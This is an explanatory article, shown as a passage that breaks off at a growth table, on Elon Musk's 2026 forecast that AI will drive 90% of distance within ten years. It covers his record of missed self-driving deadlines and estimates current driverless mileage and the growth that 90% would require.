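# Elon Musk's prediction that AI will drive 90% of distance within ten years

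## What Musk said and what would make it true

Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla, predicted on 18 May 2026 that in ten years artificial intelligence (AI) would probably do 90% of all driving, measured by distance. People still do most of the driving today. Many cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while a driver watches, and a few thousand taxis in American cities carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

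### The remarks in Tel Aviv

Musk made the prediction at the Samson International Smart Mobility Summit, a two-day conference run by Israel's Ministry of Transport and Road Safety at Expo Tel Aviv. He was due to attend in person in March as guest of honour, but the war with Iran forced the organisers to postpone, according to Jewish Insider's *Elon Musk lauds Israeli innovation as ‘No. 1 in the world’* (2026). When the summit met in May, he joined by live video from Austin, Texas, where it was about 2:30 in the morning. He said he was absent because of SpaceX's coming stock-market listing, while the transport minister, Miri Regev, cited the security situation, as The Media Line (2026) reported. Daniella Gera-Margaliot, the ministry's deputy director general, interviewed him. The conversation also covered humanoid robots and the future of the economy, and the driving forecast took up only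 a few sentences.

Outlets that quote those sentences directly agree on the main claim about self-driving cars, that "probably 90% of all distance driven will be driven by the AI". They differ on the words before it. Reuters' *Tesla's Musk expects widespread use in US of cars without human monitors* (2026) begins the quotation with "Five years from now and certainly 10 years from now", followed by an ellipsis and the 90% claim. Ynetnews has "My guess is, 10 years from now" and doesn't mention five years. *Elon Musk Predicts Driving Your Own Car Will Be 'Rare'* (2026), from The Western Journal, a partisan American site, has "Like 10 years from now".

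These can all be accurate if Musk began to say something about five to ten years, broke off and started again with ten, and Reuters cut the words in between. In his next sentence, he said that driving one's own car would be "quite a niche thing" in ten years, so the 90% most likely refers to ten years too, which puts the deadline in May 2036. Some retellings also mention five years, which would put the deadline in May 2031. The Asia Business Daily's *It Will Be Quite Rare for People to Drive Themselves* (2026) attached the 90% to "within five years, and certainly within ten years". Tesla North's *Elon Musk Drops Massive Hint About Upcoming SpaceX IPO at Mobility Summit* (2026), a fan site's article based on someone else's transcript, gave a range of five to ten years.

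The reports disagree more over what the 90% is a share of. Globes' *Elon Musk* (2026) gives his estimate as AI driving "about 90% of all vehicles". NDTV's *Israel Is Number One In World In Innovation* (2026) has nearly the same passage in slightly different English, so both outlets may have worked from one translated text that the organisers handed out. CTech's *Elon Musk* (2026) applies the figure to "all transportation", which would include trains and aircraft. Basenor's *Musk* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, adds the word "globally", which appears in none of the direct quotations. WhichCar (2026), an Australian motoring site, opened its story with driverless vehicles making up "the majority" of traffic, a much weaker claim that 51% would satisfy. The prediction should be measured by distance, because all the direct quotations use it.

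### Who is driving, and who is responsible

Distance driven means the total miles or kilometres that road vehicles cover in a year, with or without passengers. American statisticians call it vehicle miles travelled. A mile driven by a bus with forty people aboard counts the same as a mile driven by a car with one.

Deciding which of those miles AI has driven is harder. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for vehicles, sorts automation into six levels:

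- At Level 0 the driver does everything, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. Cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead is the familiar case.
- At Level 2 it does both at once, and the driver must watch the road throughout.
- At Level 3 the car also watches the road, in limited conditions such as slow motorway traffic, but a person has to take over when it signals.
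- At Level 4 nobody has to take over. The car copes with trouble by itself, if need be by pulling over, so long as it stays within its operating area: the roads, weather and conditions in which it may drive.
- Level 5 would be the same without the limits, on any road a person could manage.

The levels classify cars by who is responsible for what, and depend very little on how well the software drives. A car that drives across a city for an hour without a mistake is still at Level 2 if someone has to watch it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is at Level 2. It drives on city streets and responds to traffic lights and road signs, but the driver has to stay attentive, which is why Tesla added "Supervised" to the name in 2024, according to WhichCar. Level 2 software is driver assistance. A car is driverless when software drives it and no person in the vehicle is responsible for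 driving or for watching the road, which in practice means Level 4 today.

Driverless cars could reach the public as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, or as cars that households own. A company owns the robotaxi, picks the streets it serves, and can offer remote assistance, in which a person helps over a network when the car is stuck or unsure. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, had about 3,700 robotaxis when Musk spoke. Tesla had fewer than 30 running without a human monitor, in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US* (2026). A household that owns a driverless car would expect it to drive everywhere the household goes. Electrek noted in May that Tesla had sold customers the software for this since 2015 but had never delivered it. In October 2026 Tesla's vice-president for AI, Ashok Elluswamy,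 expected to release an unsupervised FSD for ordinary buyers around the second quarter of 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克大胆预测：只要不受监管限制，特斯拉终将主导全球客运市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call.

Musk talked about "your own car", which sounds like the household version. Either version, or a mixture of the two, could make his 90% prediction true, but they would require very different numbers of cars.

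### Why distance differs from cars and trips

A hypothetical small town has four robotaxis and ten residents who have kept their own cars. Each robotaxi covers 45,000 miles a year. Each resident drives 2,000 miles a year, all on short errands. The robotaxis cover 180,000 of the town's 200,000 miles, or 90%, although they are only four of its fourteen cars, or 29%. If the average robotaxi ride is nine miles and the average errand is two, the robotaxis make 20,000 of the town's 30,000 trips, or two thirds.

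In this town, Musk's prediction about distance would be right, but the version reported in Globes, about 90% of vehicles, would be badly wrong. His companion remark would also be doubtful, since ten residents still drive their own cars every week and it is odd to call that a niche.

AI's share of distance can also be smaller than its share of vehicles. If nine driverless cars cover 10,000 miles each and a person drives one lorry for 110,000, AI drives 90% of the vehicles but only 45% of the distance. Musk's number therefore depends on who drives the vehicles that cover the most miles, and a fleet of busy robotaxis could raise it much faster than the same number of cars that are usually parked.

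### Open points in the wording

Musk did not say where his forecast applies, but taken literally, "all distance driven" covers the world. In the same talk he expected cars without human monitors to be widespread in the United States by the end of 2026 and hoped they would come to Israel, where he was unsure whether FSD had approval. The forecast is easier to meet in the United States alone, because robotaxis already run there, and the world seems unlikely to reach 90% while the countries that started first fall short. Evidence against the forecast for the United States therefore counts at least as heavily against it for the world, but progress there is much weaker evidence that the world will reach 90%. Musk sometimes sets geographic limits, as in October, when he restricted a different forecast, about Tesla's own share of passenger travel, to countries that let the company operate freely.

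He also did not say which vehicles he meant. "All distance driven" includes lorries, vans and buses, yet he put the AI "in a self-driving car". The difference matters at a threshold as high as 90%. If lorries and buses covered a tenth of the distance and people still drove all of them, software would have to drive every mile that cars cover. If heavy vehicles were not counted, people could still drive a tenth of the car miles.

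Whether the prediction comes true depends most on whether miles AI drives under human supervision count. Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla commentator who shared the clip, added that AI already drove more than 90% of the miles he travels. He can only have meant miles he supervised himself in an ordinary Tesla. According to The Asia Business Daily, Tesla owners had passed 10 billion miles with supervised FSD by May 2026, 50 times the 200 million driverless miles Waymo had reached by February.

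The narrow count of AI-driven distance includes only driverless miles, while the broad count also includes miles that driver assistance covers under a person's supervision. Level 3 driving belongs only in the broad count because someone in the car still has to be ready to drive.

The narrow count is closer to what Musk seems to have meant. He had just described cars with no people or monitors in them, he then said "The car will drive you", and Reuters understood him to be forecasting that cars with no humans will be ubiquitous. The broad count has some support too. "Driven by the AI" is literally true of a supervised Tesla on a motorway, and Musk used the same 90% for supervised driving in a 2014 interview that WhichCar found. But the broad count is generous, since it also includes simple lane-keeping systems that few people would call self-driving. If the forecast fails on the broad count,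 it fails on the narrow one too. If it passes only on the broad count, software will be doing most of the steering in 2036, but people will still have a job to do behind the wheel, and driving will not have become a niche activity.

Robotaxis also drive empty miles, with no passenger aboard, on the way to the next customer or back to the depot. These miles count as distance driven, so they raise AI's share, but not by much. If driverless cars drove one empty mile for every two with somebody inside, AI could reach 90% of all distance by driving about 86% of the miles that carry people. (Of 100 such miles, AI would drive 86 and people 14. AI's 43 empty miles would bring its total to 129 out of 143.) Growth in travel would also make 90% easier to reach. If total distance rose by half, people could keep driving 15% of today's total and still account for only a tenth of the new one.

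The share of distance has to be measured over some period, and the natural choice is the year ending in May 2036, because miles from earlier years don't show how people travel by then. Musk said "my guess" and "probably", which suggests that 90% is a rough figure. He would be about right if the share were 85% and wrong if it were 40%, even if 40% might look impressive from 2026.

### The reasons he gave

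Musk argues that people drive mainly with their eyes and brain, which he called "a biological neural net", as quoted by Tesla North. Cameras and a good enough digital neural network should therefore be enough for a car. Tesla's software uses such a network, a program that engineers train on large numbers of examples instead of writing out every rule by hand. Tesla therefore does without radar, which finds objects by radio waves, and lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light.

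Cameras are cheap, and Tesla already builds them into the cars it sells. In principle, a software update could make a supervised car driverless, which could help AI reach 90% of distance sooner because owners wouldn't have to buy new cars first.

Human drivers show that vision can be enough when there is a human brain behind it, but not that a network small enough to run in a car can do the brain's part, which is the difficult half of the problem. At the same summit, Anna Michlin of Innoviz, an Israeli lidar maker with an interest in the answer, told The Media Line that safe driving in all conditions takes cameras, radar and lidar together. She said that cameras depend on light, while lidar supplies its own, and that radar misses small objects. Musk's forecast could still come true if he is wrong on this point, because miles driven by Waymos with lidar count as much as miles driven by Teslas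 without it.

His other reason was that he expected the software to become "at least an order of magnitude safer" than human drivers, meaning it would crash at most a tenth as often. According to Globes, he called the path to safer-than-human driving "absolutely clear". In Tel Aviv he described the tenfold improvement as still to come, but Electrek pointed out that six weeks earlier he had written that FSD was already ten times safer.

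A tenfold gain in safety would give governments a strong reason to permit driverless cars and people a strong reason to ride in them, but it would not be enough to put the cars on the road. The published accounts of the talk don't cover how many driverless cars factories would have to build by 2036, what a ride or a car would cost, or what would happen to the ordinary cars people own now. To reach 90% of distance, companies would have to build or convert enormous numbers of cars, governments would have to let them run without anyone inside responsible for driving, and the software would have to handle most of the roads and weather people now drive in. A great many drivers would also have to prefer being driven, whatever the price turns out to be.

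## Musk's earlier forecasts about self-driving cars

When Musk spoke in Tel Aviv, he had been predicting dates for self-driving cars for more than twelve years. Most of those dates have passed, so readers can compare his forecasts with what Tesla and its competitors had on the road by then.

### The same 90% in 2013

In September 2013 Musk told the Financial Times that Tesla should be able to automate "90 percent of miles driven within three years". Ackerman quotes him in *Tesla Working Towards 90 Percent Autonomous Car Within Three Years* as adding that this was "not speculation". Tesla was only starting the work. According to Engadget's *Tesla's 'autopilot' car project targets 90 percent of miles driven* (2013), the company was advertising for a driver-assistance engineer, and Musk wrote that the system would use small cameras and radar but probably no lidar.

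The 2013 forecast covered what a Tesla could do, while the 2026 forecast covers all driving by all vehicles. A car that can handle 90% of its owner's miles still needs a driver for the rest, and the driver has to stay alert because the miles the car can't handle can come without warning. If every car in the world had met the 2013 forecast and every owner had used the software whenever possible, AI would have driven 90% of distance by the broad count, which includes supervised driving, and none by the narrow count, which excludes it.

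Musk said in the same interview that it was "incredibly hard to get the last few percent", and Ackerman suggested that going from 90% to 95% might take as much effort as reaching 90%.

By September 2016 Tesla's software, then called Autopilot, steered mainly on motorways. In November 2022 FSD, which also handles city streets, reached every North American customer who had paid for it. By May 2026 the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt was saying that it drove more than 90% of his miles. The forecast therefore came true for at least some owners, between six and ten years late.

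### Complete autonomy, a year or two away

In October 2014 Musk said that a Tesla would probably be "90-percent capable of autopilot" the following year, and that by 2023 people would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination. Tesla released Autopilot on time, in October 2015, but only for motorways. Nobody could safely sleep in a Tesla in 2023, but the forecast was fairly accurate for the industry, because Waymo was by then carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

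He soon brought the date forward. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in June 2016 he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem". That October he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Tesla didn't make the drive by then. In February 2018 he said it was three months away, or six at most, but Tesla missed that deadline too.

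Also in October 2016, he announced that new Teslas would leave the factory with all the hardware they needed to become fully self-driving one day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla cars could be fully autonomous in 2017, Elon Musk says*. This turned out to be wrong. Tesla has acknowledged that even Hardware 3, a computer it introduced in 2019, can't support unsupervised FSD. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company passed over a shareholder question about when owners of Hardware 3 cars would learn whether they could upgrade for free.

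From 2018 to 2023 Musk said nearly every year that Teslas would drive themselves by the end of that year or the next. He made the most specific of these forecasts in April 2019, when he said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". He acknowledged that regulators would not approve them everywhere. At the end of 2020 Tesla had no robotaxis. It carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car.

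### What he told the governors in 2017

In July 2017, at a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island, Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked Musk what the car industry would look like in ten years. "I think almost all cars produced will be autonomous in ten years," Musk answered, and he said it would be rare to find one that wasn't. Lucchesi's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Says Regular Cars Will be Like Horses* gives the fullest text of the remarks.

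Musk then explained why the cars on the road would change more slowly than the cars being built. Cars last 15 to 20 years, so each year's new cars make up only about 5% to 7% of the fleet. He therefore expected it to take another five to ten years for most cars on the road to be autonomous or electric. At the replacement rate he gave, replacing half the fleet would take seven and a half to ten years. In twenty years, he said, cars would have no steering wheel, and owning a car that people drive would be like owning a horse.

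The part of the forecast about new cars has a deadline of July 2027 and will almost certainly prove wrong, because nearly every new car on sale in December 2026 needs a driver. It would be closer to correct if "autonomous" included driver assistance, which is how Musk sometimes uses the word. In October 2024, he said Tesla was making about 35,000 "autonomous vehicles" a week (Fortune, 2024), but all of them needed an attentive driver.

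Musk's date for the end of ordinary driving has hardly moved. In 2017 he expected human driving to be a curiosity by 2037, and in 2026 he expected AI to drive 90% of distance by 2036. His 2017 timetable had nearly all new cars able to drive themselves by 2027, which left ten years to replace older cars. If carmakers reach that point in 2032 instead, a ten-year replacement would last until 2042. To meet the 2036 date, AI would have to take over driving faster than that, for example through heavily used robotaxis or software updates.

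### Half the American population

In July 2025, a month after the Austin launch, Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis would probably reach half the population of the United States by the end of the year. He made this conditional on regulatory approval and said in the same answer that "we are being very cautious", according to Fortune (2025). By October he expected the service to cover eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In January 2026 the service covered Austin and San Francisco, and only some of the paid rides in Austin had no safety driver, according to Fortune (2026).

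That month Tesla announced a smaller plan to launch in seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June. It had launched in three of them by then and added Tampa and Orlando in July, often serving only outlying neighbourhoods, according to *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters article carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. By December the service ran in eight cities, all in Texas or Florida, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). Even a service that reached everyone in both states would cover only about 55 million people, a third of the roughly 170 million who make up half the American population.

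The condition about regulators makes the forecast harder to score, since Musk can blame any shortfall on them. Rules slowed Tesla down in some places, but they explain only part of the miss. When analysts asked in July 2026 why the fleet was still so small, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, also cited "kinks" in the software and in how the service was run, and said the company wanted to fix them in a small fleet first.

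### The forecasts of 2026

On an earnings call in January, four months before his Tel Aviv forecast, Musk guessed that a person would be driving for "probably less than 5% of miles driven" in "the future" (Michigan Public, 2026). This is consistent with 90% by 2036 if the last few percent take longer, but nobody can score the guess because he gave no year.

The same is true of a bolder claim he made in October. He said that Tesla would eventually provide more than half of all passenger miles in every country that lets it operate freely, and he invited people to check the prediction later. He gave no date, so they could never prove it false. The January remark left room for Waymo and other competitors to do much of the driving, as IT之家 pointed out, while the October claim gives Tesla most of the market. The October claim also uses passenger miles, so a mile driven with three people aboard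 counts as three.

In January, Musk expected driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026, pending approval, and in May he still expected them to be widespread there by then. With less than a month left, they are in eight cities in two states, far short of what he forecast.

On 3 December, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He said he would be "shocked" if it did not, but added that customers could only get it where regulators allowed it (trend.at, 2026, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*). His forecast for 2027 is therefore about what the software can do, and people outside Tesla will struggle to check it in countries that ban unsupervised use.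 Ehsan notes that Musk was far more careful minutes later, when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, and he answered that "the taxi life is a hard life".

Musk's stated confidence has been a poor guide to his accuracy. He was "certain" in February 2019 that Teslas would drive themselves without intervention that year, he promised the million robotaxis "for sure", and he was "highly confident" in January 2021 that the cars would be more reliable than people within the year. In April 2025 he was "confident" that owners in many American cities could sleep in their cars by December. All four forecasts failed, while his date for the Austin launch, which he called tentative, was right to the day. If his confident forecasts were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of four failures in a row would be 1 in 10,000.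 They weren't independent, because all of them depended on the same software, but the 99% still deserves a heavy discount.

### The record in one table

Delays run to early December 2026 where Tesla has still not delivered.

| Made | Forecast | Due | What had happened by then | Result and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2013 | A Tesla can do 90% of miles | Sept 2016 | Driver assistance, mainly on motorways | Met late under supervision, by 6 to 10 years |
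| Oct 2014 | People can sleep in the car until they arrive | 2023 | Tesla drivers had to watch the road | Missed by Tesla, about 3 years so far |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | Tesla drivers had to watch the road | Missed, 9 years so far |
| July 2017 | Almost all new cars autonomous | July 2027 | Not yet due | Open, very unlikely |
| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | Dec 2020 | None | Missed, 6 years so far |
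| Aug 2022 | Self-driving in wide release in the US | Dec 2022 | FSD available to all buyers, with supervision | Met on time in a weak sense |
| Jan 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin | June 2025 | Paid rides with a safety monitor | Met late, by 7 months |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | Dec 2025 | Service in two urban areas | Missed, 11 months so far |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised FSD for some private owners | Dec 2025 | Not released | Missed, now expected around the second quarter of 2027 |
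| Jan 2026 | Cybercab production starts | April 2026 | Production started, very slowly | Met on time |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the US | Dec 2026 | Eight cities by 3 December | Open for a few weeks, almost certain to fail |
| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere | Dec 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

Musk's forecasts have been most accurate for things that Tesla could do by itself within a few months, such as starting a production line or opening a small service, and least accurate when the date depended on software that nobody had yet written. He didn't become more cautious about these software-dependent forecasts with experience. After each miss, he usually postponed the date by another year or so.

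Another of Musk's forecasts reaches its deadline this month. In July 2025 he said that owners would "confidently next year" be able to add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet (Fortune, 2025). Ordinary owners can't do this until they have the unsupervised software.

### What he stands to gain

Musk is Tesla's largest shareholder, and the company's share price depends on these forecasts. Ehsan notes that self-driving supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value, and that the shares cost about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027. Few investors would pay that much for a company that made only human-driven cars.

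Musk's pay also depends on self-driving cars. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award of Tesla shares that could be worth about $1 trillion. The shares come in twelve parts, and to earn each one Musk has to bring Tesla to a set market value, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet an operating target. One of these targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, the number he once promised for 2020. Another is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, and the award defines FSD loosely enough that the supervised version may count. Tesla had 1.74 million supervised subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese report on its results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

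Musk could meet the robotaxi target with AI driving far less than 90% of the distance. A million robotaxis that each covered 50,000 miles a year would drive 50 billion miles, or about 1.5% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles that vehicles cover in the United States each year.

Musk has a financial reason to name early dates, since investors who expect driverless cars soon will pay more for Tesla shares today. Investors who lost money have sued over such statements. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed one of these suits, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague for investors to rely on. A forecast for 2036 carries even less risk for Musk, because he will benefit from higher share prices for ten years before anyone can prove it wrong.

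There is also good evidence that Musk believes what he says. He called a regular $25,000 Tesla "pointless" in 2024, and in January 2026 he announced the end of the Model S and Model X because the company was moving to "a future that is based on autonomy". Tesla will stop making its Cybertruck pickup in mid-2027 to free capacity for the Cybercab, according to trend.at. If Musk were only trying to raise Tesla's share price, he would probably have kept more of the ordinary cars. But he was acting on the same belief when he gave the earlier dates that turned out to be wrong, so his sincerity is little evidence that his timing is right now.

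### Late, but how late

This record gives some support to the many people who dismiss the 2036 forecast, but less than the number of misses suggests. Most of the failed forecasts from 2015 to 2023 were the same forecast with a new date, and they all failed because Tesla had not solved one problem. They were also about Tesla, whereas the 2036 forecast can come true if Waymo and Chinese companies do the driving. Waymo had driverless cars in service years before Tesla did.

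A fairer way to use the record is to ask how much his dates slip and to apply the same slippage to 2036. The trouble is that different cases give very different answers:

- The 2013 forecast allowed three years and took nine to thirteen, three to four times as long. The Austin forecast allowed five months and took twelve, or 2.4 times as long. Stretching ten years by these factors moves 90% to somewhere between 2050 and the late 2060s.
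- Adding the 2013 forecast's delay of six to ten years, without stretching anything, gives 2042 to 2046.
- The 2014 forecast about sleeping in the car allowed nine years. If Tesla releases unsupervised FSD in the spring of 2027 and it is good enough to sleep in, that will have taken between twelve and thirteen years, about 1.4 times as long. The same factor gives 2040.

The last case is the closest in length to the Tel Aviv forecast, and it suggests that Musk's longer forecasts slip less in proportion to their length. But it is only one case, and it assumes that Tesla keeps its newest date. All of these estimates also understate his delays, because they leave out forecasts that are still unmet, such as the million robotaxis, whose delays nobody can measure yet. The estimates are still useful as a rough correction. Each puts the 90% mark after 2036, and a reader who knew nothing else about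 self-driving cars should expect Musk to be late again.

Musk's supporters are partly right that he delivers late, since Tesla did eventually run cars without drivers, which some people said in 2019 it would never do. But he had forecast a million robotaxis, and when driverless rides began, five years after the deadline, Tesla ran them with a few dozen cars at most. That shows the software can work in some places, but Musk has no record, good or bad, with driverless cars on the scale that 90% would need. His new forecast also has a deadline, so if AI doesn't reach 90% of distance until 2045, he will have been wrong about 2036 even though he was right about where driving was going.

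The next year will be a better test of Musk's forecast than his past statements are. The most important step towards 90% is unsupervised FSD in customers' cars, due around the second quarter of 2027, even if cars with Hardware 3 can't have it. If Tesla releases it on time and owners can use it on most roads, the earlier delays will be much weaker evidence about 2036. If the release slips by another two years, only about seven years will remain for everything that has to come afterwards.

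## Mileage counts and the distance AI drives today

Driverless cars now cover about 0.01% of the distance driven in the United States. That share would have to grow about 9,000-fold for Musk to be right. Adding supervised FSD miles brings the share to roughly 0.3%. Both percentages are estimates calculated from company announcements and one state regulator's data, because no government adds up the miles AI drives.

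### How far everyone drives

Vehicles in the United States covered 3,337 billion miles in the twelve months to June 2026, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). The agency has traffic counters at more than 5,000 places. Each month, it estimates the percentage change in traffic from the same month a year earlier and applies it to that earlier month's total. It revises the results as better data come in. Its initial full-year total for 2025 was 3,323.8 billion miles, and by August 2026 it had added another 135 million. That revision is tiny relative to the national total, but Waymo needed about eight months to drive as far in early 2026.

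American traffic has grown slowly, by 0.9% in the latest year and by 21% since 2001. At the current pace, vehicles will cover about 3.65 trillion miles in the year to May 2036. To reach 90%, AI would have to drive about 3.3 trillion of those miles, almost as many as all American vehicles cover today.

Nobody measures the world's traffic this carefully. Roughly 1.5 billion cars, lorries and buses are in use, and if they average 8,000 miles a year, they cover 12 trillion miles a year in total, between three and four times the American figure. This estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter in either direction, but the error hardly matters while AI's share is so small.

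### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo publishes a running total of "rider-only" miles, which its cars drive without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million. American vehicles together cover that distance in about 43 minutes.

AI's share of the distance driven in a year should be calculated from recent miles, not the total since a service began. Waymo's cumulative count was 127 million miles at the end of September 2025, 170.7 million at the end of December and a little over 220 million at the end of March. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove 100.6 million miles and all American vehicles drove 1,643.6 billion, so Waymo's share was 0.006%, or about one mile in 16,000.

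The true figure is somewhat higher, because Waymo's total leaves out its newer cities. It covers only Phoenix (92.1 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the company was open to the public in 14 cities by early September. Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 cars. About 3,100 work in the five areas counted in Waymo's total. The other 700 or so, just under a fifth, are in places such as Miami, Nashville and Dallas.

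Herger also estimates that Waymo gives about 4 million rides a month, which looks far too high. He scales up from 1.4 million rides in the Bay Area alone, but all of California had a record 1.53 million in September. Waymo said in October that it gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 2.2 million a month.

### Tesla, China and driverless lorries

Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles on 22 July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total was about 2 million at the end of September, and on 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Tesla didn't say whether these included supervised rides or testing (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). But according to an account of the shareholder meeting carried by Sina, Tesla's robotaxi safety report counts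 all 10 million as driverless.

People have used these words loosely before, so some caution is warranted. A summary of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), lists a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles in Austin. Every robotaxi there still carried an employee who watched the road, so none of those miles belong in the narrow count. Tesla's Bay Area rides don't belong in it either, because they use the supervised software with a driver, according to a footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

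The 10 million figure is at least physically possible. To reach it, Tesla's cars would have had to drive 8 million miles in the nine weeks after the end of September. Kothari puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 cars, based on a tracking site that relies on volunteers and public records. A fleet of 1,300 could cover that distance if each car drove about 100 miles a day. At that pace, Tesla would log about 46 million driverless miles in a year.

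Several Chinese companies also run robotaxis. Baidu, the largest of them, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025, half as many as Waymo reported a year later. Driverless lorries add very little distance so far, since even a hundred of them, each covering 150,000 miles a year, would together drive only 15 million miles a year.

### The sum for the narrow count

The most recent mileage data come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which requires robotaxi companies to report their driving. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second. The table is based on the assumption that Waymo's miles elsewhere grew at the same rate.

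| Driverless miles in the US | Basis | Miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, five areas | First half of 2026, doubled and raised by 18% | 237 million |
| Waymo, newer cities | Same distance per car as in the five areas | 54 million |
| Tesla | Pace of October and November 2026 | 46 million |
| Total | | About 340 million |

Dividing this by 3,337 billion gives 0.01%. The estimate is probably a little too high for Waymo, since its cars are likely to drive less in cities where its service has just opened. It leaves out smaller American operators such as Amazon's Zoox.

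If robotaxis and driverless lorries in other countries drive as far as those in America, the world's driverless distance is about 680 million miles a year, or 0.006% of the 12 trillion miles driven worldwide. If they drive twice as far, the share rises to 0.008%, which is still below the driverless share of American driving.

Most of these mileage figures come from companies with an interest in reporting high numbers, and only California gives outsiders a way to check them. Waymo's figures are consistent with the state's data, which imply that it drove about 28 million miles there in the second quarter. That is roughly 55% of the 50 million miles Waymo added to its own total, and California also accounts for 55% of the company's all-time miles. Tesla's figure can't be checked this way, but excluding Tesla would only lower the American share to 0.009%.

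A bigger limitation is that Waymo and Tesla choose where their cars drive. A million miles in Phoenix add to the national total and are good evidence of how a car performs in Phoenix, but not of how it would perform on a farm track in Vermont. City counts are even weaker evidence. In the third quarter, the area listed in Waymo's California filing grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 because the state had approved an expansion. Hubbard interprets this as more a statement of intent than a measure of growth.

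### Empty miles

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. The number of rides fell by 3% over the same period, to 4.08 million, but the average ride lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles.

Miles driven without a passenger made up more than four fifths of the 18% growth. These empty miles rose from about 11.6 million to 16 million, or 38%, while miles with a passenger rose from about 16.5 million to 17.3 million, or 5%.

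Hubbard offers three possible reasons for the empty miles: Waymo kept adding cars through a slow July and August, it was preparing to enter new territory, and it may have spread its cars less efficiently while it was only partly back on the freeways, which it had stopped using in May. The share of empty miles can fall. An earlier analysis by Matthew Raifman found that the share of miles with a passenger rose from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, though it has since fallen to 52%.

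Empty miles count towards Musk's 90%. If every driverless car ran as empty as Waymo's did in California last summer, AI could reach 90% of distance while driving only 82% of the miles that carry people. Driverless cars would then add 76 empty miles to the roads for every 100 miles that carried somebody, and cities would probably restrict or charge for empty driving long before it reached that level. Operators also have reason to cut empty miles, since each one uses electricity and staff time and wears out the car without earning a fare. Waymo's remote assistance team stepped in 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so a car with no passenger seems to need about as much help as any other.

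Waymo has at least 2,100 robotaxis in California, so the same data imply that each averages at most about 63,000 miles a year, including 33,000 with a passenger. Mileage per car affects how many cars AI would need to drive 90% of distance, and how quickly factories could build them.

### The growth that 90% requires

To go from 0.01% to 90%, the share would have to grow 9,000-fold. The year that ends in May 2036 has its midpoint in late November 2035, nine years from now. At a constant growth rate, the share would have to multiply by about 2.75 (the ninth root of 9,000) every year. Starting from the lower figure of 0.006% and allowing ten full years gives 2.6, so the exact starting point matters little.

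Growth at a constant rate is unrealistic near the end, though, because AI's share of American driving distance would jump from 33% at the end of 2034 to 90% a year later. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve instead. Growth is fast while most people don't yet have the product, then slows once the remaining customers are the hardest to serve or the least interested.

The standard version, the logistic curve, assumes that the odds (the miles AI drives divided by the miles people drive) multiply by the same factor every year. The odds are now 1 to 9,999. At 90% they would be 9 to 1, about 90,000 times higher, so getting there in nine years means multiplying by about 3.55 a year, the ninth root of 90,000. When AI's share is tiny, it nearly equals the odds, so the share would also have to multiply by about 3.55 a year in the early years, well above 2.75.

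| End of | Constant growth | S-shaped growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2028 | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| 2030 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 2032 | 4% | 17% |
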